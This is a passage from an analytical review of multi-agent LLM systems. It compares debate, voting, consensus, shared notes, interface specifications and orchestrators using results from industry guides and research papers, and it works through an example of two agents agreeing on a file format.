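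Yan also considered letting the agents talk out their differences, as two engineers would, but he thought that agents in 2025 couldn't do this much more reliably than a single agent could work alone. Of the post's claims, this one is the closest to debate, but the post doesn't test it. The game example is invented, and Yan admits it may seem contrived. The post also gives a real example from older coding tools, in which a large model described an edit and a small model made it. The small model often misinterpreted the description when it was slightly ambiguous.

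In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans a research project, sends subagents to search in parallel and combines what they find. On an internal test, the system beat a single agent by 90.2%. The subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, so this is evidence for dividing up a search, not for mutual critique. The team also had a larger token budget. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

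The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic wrote that teams were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents, including most coding. It had also seen vague instructions cause problems. When subagents were asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent can drop duplicate work from a research report, but a game with mismatched parts has to be rebuilt.

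By April 2026, Yan recommended using several agents in some cases, with only one agent writing while others review its work or give advice (*Multi-Agents*, 2026). Cognition's reviewing agent found an average of two bugs in each set of changes proposed by its coding agent, Devin, and about 58% of those bugs were severe. The reviewer worked best when it hadn't seen Devin's context. Devin then used what it knew of the user's instructions to decide which criticisms to accept. Yan doesn't report how many of the reviewer's complaints were wrong, or what Devin would have found by checking its own work with a fresh context.

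In this setup, critique goes in one direction and a single agent is responsible for the result. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide larger jobs among several Devins, but Yan calls free negotiation among many agents "mostly a distraction". He says it is still an open problem how to get one agent's discovery to the other agents whose work it should change.

Anthropic became more cautious about teams of agents in *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), which reports that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and that teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses information. It still recommends a separate verifier with explicit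 criteria, because a verifier can run tests without knowing how the code was written. The main danger is that the verifier runs only one or two tests and declares success.

Anthropic's later guide, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), describes several failures that resemble those in debates. A verifier without clear criteria approves whatever it gets. A writer that can't satisfy its critic goes back and forth with it without converging. Agents working independently on the same code make incompatible changes without noticing. Anthropic suggests that most developers start with an orchestrator. In October 2026, it went further and told developers that using fewer subagents can improve quality as well as reduce cost and delay.

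Both companies have a commercial interest in the advice they give. Cognition's advice describes the design of its own products, including the reviewer whose results it reports. Anthropic offers subagents, sessions that message one another and supervised teams, and requests from subagents count towards a customer's usage limits. Its advice to use fewer agents is somewhat more credible because it could reduce the usage Anthropic sells, although cheaper and better agents also attract customers. Not every practitioner has grown more cautious. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) reports that better models have made direct messaging between agents usable, when it used to be too fragile.

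### From symptoms to causes

The companies now agree that one agent should keep the plan coherent, and their experience makes this view worth taking seriously. But they chose which successes and failures to describe, and neither published a comparison between teams that debated a plan and similar teams that didn't. Cemri and colleagues avoid some of this selection bias by labelling successful runs too. They still have no control group for critique, because the frameworks differ in roles, prompts and workflow as well as in reviewers.

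A run can fail because its output is badly formatted, even if the team's reasoning is sound. *MASLab* (2025) examined a framework called AgentVerse on mathematics problems and found that 57% of its failures came from output in the wrong format and 43% from wrong answers. The paper also reports similar formatting problems in a debate method. Counting such failures as evidence against debate would exaggerate the harm done by criticism.

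The labels also describe symptoms rather than causes. "Ignored another agent's input" could mean that the agent disagreed with the message, misunderstood it or had already finished the work, and each needs a different remedy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a developer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures to expect. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) describes failure data with explicit root causes as "extremely scarce".

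Researchers can test a suspected cause by restarting a failed run just before the mistake and changing one thing, such as adding a question that an agent failed to ask. They also need unchanged reruns for comparison, like those of Paliskara and colleagues, because the team might often have avoided or recovered from a mistake that looks decisive in the transcript.

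## Experiments that change how agents reach and keep agreements

Changing one rule while keeping the rest of a team's set-up fixed can reveal more about causes than reading transcripts can. If a failure disappears under the new rule, the rule mattered, at least in that set-up. However, a change can fix a failure without addressing its original cause. For example, an agent that rewrites both halves of a program will repair a clash of file formats whether the clash came from a misunderstanding or a broken promise.

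### Voting, consensus and independent drafts

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, changed only the rule for ending a debate. Three copies of Llama 3, each with an expert persona, discussed a question in turn. Under the three consensus rules, each agent marked whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents discussed the question for three rounds and then voted on complete answers by casting one vote each, ranking the answers, dividing points among them or approving as many as they liked. The table gives average scores and omits approval voting.

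| Test | 8B model, voting | 8B model, consensus | 70B model, voting | 70B model, consensus | 70B model, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (several-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
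| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks. With the small model, voting led by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning, and consensus led by 2.8 on knowledge. Most of voting's advantage came from the murder mysteries, apparently because the small model had trouble following the prompt under the consensus rules. With the larger model, only the gap on SQuAD remained large, and one agent reasoning step by step beat both kinds of debate on four of the six tests.

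Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42, but agents could not vote before the end of the third round, so the difference comes mostly from the experiment's set-up. The study does not report how many tokens each method used.

The voting and consensus rules both choose a complete answer, so with plans they would usually avoid the mismatches that can arise when agents vote on each part separately. A vote at least shows which agents preferred another plan, but quick consensus is weak evidence that every agent has understood the plan. Under majority consensus, 80% of the MMLU debates ended in the first round, and agents often just improved on the first speaker's draft.

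Approval voting failed because the agents approved too many answers. As a result, 59% of the MMLU debates reached the round limit without a decision, and the software then used the first agent's answer. Using the first answer is a poor way to settle an exam question, but it is a good way to choose between options that would both work, such as JSON and CSV in some plans.

Changing how agents discussed questions also affected accuracy on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading any others. A stricter version, in which agents saw one another's latest answers but could not discuss them, beat ordinary discussion by 7.4 points. Prompting agents to be critical added only 1.1 points, and extra rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. These agents seem to have benefited more from seeing other answers than from discussing them.

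### Confidence, variety and signs of a failing debate

A team can also change how much weight each view gets. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests two remedies on teams of five small agents that debate for five turns. The first gives the debate a varied start by drawing ten answers and picking the five that differ most. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward agents for correct answers and for confidence scores that match how often they are right. The agents then see one another's confidence scores. The paper's results are averages over six question-answering tests.

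| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from a varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both remedies | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The two remedies together beat a plain vote by about two points. Part of that gain could come from training on the right answers, so a better comparison is with agents that had the varied start and the same training without the confidence reward. Against those agents, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. These gains take a lot of computation for their size. Five agents over five turns produce 25 responses and the varied start adds five more, compared with five for the vote.

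The varied start raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in the opening pool from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Accuracy rose much less, so the agents often failed to choose the right answer when it was in the pool.

When agents discuss a plan, confidence scores could help with claims that are true or false, such as "CSV will lose the nested records". If two formats are equally good, a team could still let the more confident agent choose, but two copies of one model might well report the same score.

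In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs that a debate would end in a wrong answer. They measured how often agents change their answers, how often pairs of agents disagree, and how uncertain the group's final decision is. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, uncertainty in the final decision averaged 0.67 when the team was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. They then trained the agents with rewards for stable answers, early agreement and correct results. The accuracy of five-agent teams rose from 68.4% to 92.3% on GSM8K and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA.

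These gains look less impressive when compared with a single agent's score, which the main results omit. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.8% on GSM8K by itself. Removing any one of the rewards for stability or agreement lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, but Tang and colleagues did not report a version rewarded only for correct answers, so it is unclear how much the agents gained from learning to debate and how much from learning the task.

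The warning signs would detect some planning failures and miss others. If A and B swap JSON and CSV in every round, the rates of changed answers and disagreement are both at their maximum. But if both immediately agree on "JSON, with the date of each record" and interpret the date differently, both rates are zero. Rewarding early agreement could make this false consensus more common.

### Notes in place of argument

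Agents can also share what they have found without debating it. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), two agents worked separately on the same question. Whenever an agent had filled a set amount of context, a smaller model wrote a note on what the agent had established, tried and ruled out. The other agent could read the note and ask for details. The team used the answer from whichever agent reported more confidence. In the comparison teams, a planner divided the question between subagents and combined their reports.

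The teams with shared notes averaged 54.4% with Qwen3.5 and 65.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash across two web-research tests and Humanity's Last Exam. The better of the two planner-led designs averaged 49.0% and 57.6%, and a single agent averaged 45.2% and 56.0%.

Hu and colleagues describe the budgets as matched at 150 rounds, but the teams' total limits differed. Each agent with shared notes could use 150 rounds, so two agents could use 300. A planner could use 50 and each of its subagents 100, so a planner with two subagents could use 250. The paper doesn't give token totals. The main results also don't include a team whose two agents attempt the question separately and share nothing, so some of the gain may come from trying the whole question twice.

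A shared note can mislead a team even if its contents are accurate. In one run, three agents searched for a building that met eight conditions. A note on a Texas prison farm recorded that the city's population was too small, but also that the farm was the only match for an unusual clue about a professor's child. An agent that read the note chose the farm with 65% confidence, although the answer was Fort Henry. Hu and colleagues suggest marking such candidates as ruled out and having software block them from the final answer, but they did not test this.

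Agents seem willing to read shared records that they can see. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes teams of four agents that had a common store but were not told it was shared. Once a listing showed an agent another agent's entry, the agent read it in 98% of runs.

### Written interfaces and knowledge of the other task

An interface specification states what each part must look like, unlike notes, which record what agents have done. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested specifications with a clash much like the one between JSON and CSV. Two agents each wrote half the methods of a Python class, and those methods shared data. One agent had instructions to store data in lists, and the other had instructions to use dictionaries, which label each value. The agents couldn't communicate, and a script joined their code.

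Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents passed 25% of the tests when given only the methods' names and inputs, and 58% when given full descriptions that named the data structures. A single agent without a preference for lists or dictionaries improved by about as much, from 56% to 89%. The full descriptions therefore improved the code but did little to narrow the gap between two agents and one.

Chacón Sartori also gave both agents the code that sets up the shared data. The pair then scored 15.7 points below a single agent with the same information, compared with 19.8 points below when neither the pair nor the single agent had that code. Chacón Sartori takes the remaining gap as evidence that working independently itself lowers performance. But the two agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, and the experiment didn't test a pair without those instructions.

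A third agent, asked to combine two halves written from the barest descriptions, was much better at repairing the damage. It passed 52.7% of the tests with the same bare description and 88.9% with the full one, which is about what a single agent scored. An automatic report of the clashes made no difference with the bare description and lowered the score by 6.6 points with the full one. Using a third agent takes three model calls instead of one, and that agent may have rewritten the class from scratch without using the first two agents' work.

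*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested several rules on larger software projects. Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents each received a different developer's request. In complementary tasks, their parts had to share an interface. In contradictory tasks, both requests required changes to the same code, and the agents had to reconcile them. The table shows how often the combined code satisfied both requests and how many tokens the agents used relative to one agent given both requests.

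| Arrangement | Contradictory, success | Contradictory, cost | Complementary, success | Complementary, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| At the same time, free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
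| At the same time, messages at checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| At the same time, messages and both requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Letting one agent finish before the other started more than tripled success on contradictory tasks and used almost no extra tokens. Letting the agents message each other freely helped little. Success rose to 56% when each agent also received its partner's request word for word and was told to solve both. Not knowing the partner's exact task seems to explain much of the failure, although telling both agents to solve both requests also gave the team two chances to write a complete solution.

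Agents working in turn overwrote earlier work in 15% of hand-offs when they saw only the current code, and in 30% when they also saw who had edited it. Agents that saw the edit history often treated their partner's edits as failed attempts at their own task. Some pairs working at the same time agreed on a correct joint design but still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other.

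An agreement that covers several steps and both partners might prevent that last failure. In *GenCoord* (2026), an agent's commitment covers both its own work and how its partner should continue, in a form that the partner's software can carry out directly. Multi-step commitments raised success on unfamiliar tasks and reduced the number of decisions agents had to make.

### Training agents as teammates

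Developers could also train agents to cooperate instead of relying on rules. *CoRe-Code* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a planner whose plans help other agents write code. The team's measured "collaboration gain" rose during training with all three Qwen models. The planner learned to write plans that its teammates could use, but it did not have to negotiate with an agent that had a different plan.

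Hu and colleagues also trained the model that handles the agents' shared notes, rewarding it when the team succeeded. Their main comparisons do not include an untrained version, so we do not know how much the training contributed.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that trained coordination would replace hand-written roles. OpenAI trained agents to cooperate, and those agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but we can't tell from that success how much the training helped.

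### From two proposals to one file format

These results suggest a protocol for agents A and B, which have to write a program's exporter and importer. None of the experiments tests the whole protocol, and some steps have stronger support than others.

Each agent first writes a complete proposal without seeing the other's. For example, agent A proposes JSON and agent B proposes CSV. Independent drafts improved answers in experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, but it is an inference that they would also help with plans.

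The agents then criticise each other's proposals once. A points out that CSV handles the user's nested lists badly, and B points out that A's proposal doesn't cover empty fields. One round is a reasonable limit because later rounds added little in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, though that result also comes from exam questions.

A, chosen in advance, writes the plan. The plan specifies JSON, with nested lists kept as lists, empty fields written as "null", and each record's date in a field called "created". It also assigns B to merge the code. Since only A decides, the agents can't each switch to the other's format, as they might if both revised at once. The third agent in Chacón Sartori's experiment gives some support for this step, although it wrote the final code and not just a plan.

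Next, each agent restates its part by filling in a checklist. *The Agent Board* (2026) shows why free-form notes may not be enough. An agent moving 200 database tables had to pause and later resume from a note it had written. It succeeded in 1 of 20 runs when it chose what to write, and in all 20 when it had a list of the four facts it would need. Most of the failed notes lacked only the number of tables already moved. The experiment tested one agent resuming its own work, so applying the result to teammates is an inference. Paliskara and colleagues studied teams directly and found that requiring agents to read messages helped, and that adding notes and acknowledgements helped slightly more.

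The checklist for A and B includes a sample record dated 3 April 2026. A states that it will write the date as 03/04/2026. B receives that text and states that it will read it as 4 March. Before either agent starts coding, a program compares the two dates, finds that they differ and sends the plan back to A, which adds the order of day, month and year to it.

Experiments give only partial support for this check. Chacón Sartori's automatic detector flagged 67% of the pairs that failed with the barest descriptions and 56% of those that failed with full ones. It compares the structure of code, so it misses cases where two agents both use dictionaries but label the values differently. A sample record could catch that mistake. But these figures are for finished code and don't show that a check before the work would make teams more successful. *Claim Plane* (2026) does check earlier, deciding whether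 agents' intended changes may go ahead together before they edit the code.

The agents also have to keep the agreement. In *AECP* (2026), the software stores agreed interfaces as shared files and checks the finished code against them. If an interface changes, every agent that depends on it has to revisit it before finishing. A could still switch to CSV after finding a convenient library, but it would have to change the shared file, and B would learn of the switch before finishing.

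The protocol takes seven model calls: two proposals, two criticisms, one plan and two restatements. Two agents that each propose a plan and revise it twice use six calls. The number of tokens would depend on the length of the plan, and a failed check would add calls.

### The price of a central planner

If one agent makes the plan, its mistakes can affect the whole team, and the other agents may have to wait for it. Mediratta and colleagues provide some evidence of such mistakes. Their orchestrator received both requests, like the single agent, but had to give each to a subagent and could not write code itself. With Opus 4.8, success fell by 4 points on contradictory tasks and 9 on complementary ones, though these differences could be due to chance. Across six set-ups with open models, success fell further, from 60% to 46% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.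 The orchestrator had all the information, so delegation itself probably caused the drop.

The difference in token use is harder to judge. With Opus, the orchestrated team used 1.58 times as many tokens as the single agent on contradictory tasks. With the open models, it reportedly used only 0.66 times as many, which is surprisingly few for three agents, so the count may leave out some of the subagents' work.

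Evidence about delays is weaker still. Mediratta and colleagues argue that an orchestrator serving thousands of developers would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but they tested only pairs and measured tokens rather than time. One way to reduce waiting is to plan everything at the start. The planner in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) assigns separate parts of the code to agents working at the same time, and orders merges so that a changed interface is merged before the code that uses it.

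Whether an orchestrator's benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends on how the agents' tasks interact. On contradictory tasks, the open models succeeded 46% of the time with an orchestrator and 24% with free messages. On complementary tasks, free messages did better, at 66% compared with 59%. Writing an exporter and an importer is a complementary task once the team has chosen a format, so A could write the shared plan and then let B build the importer without direction.
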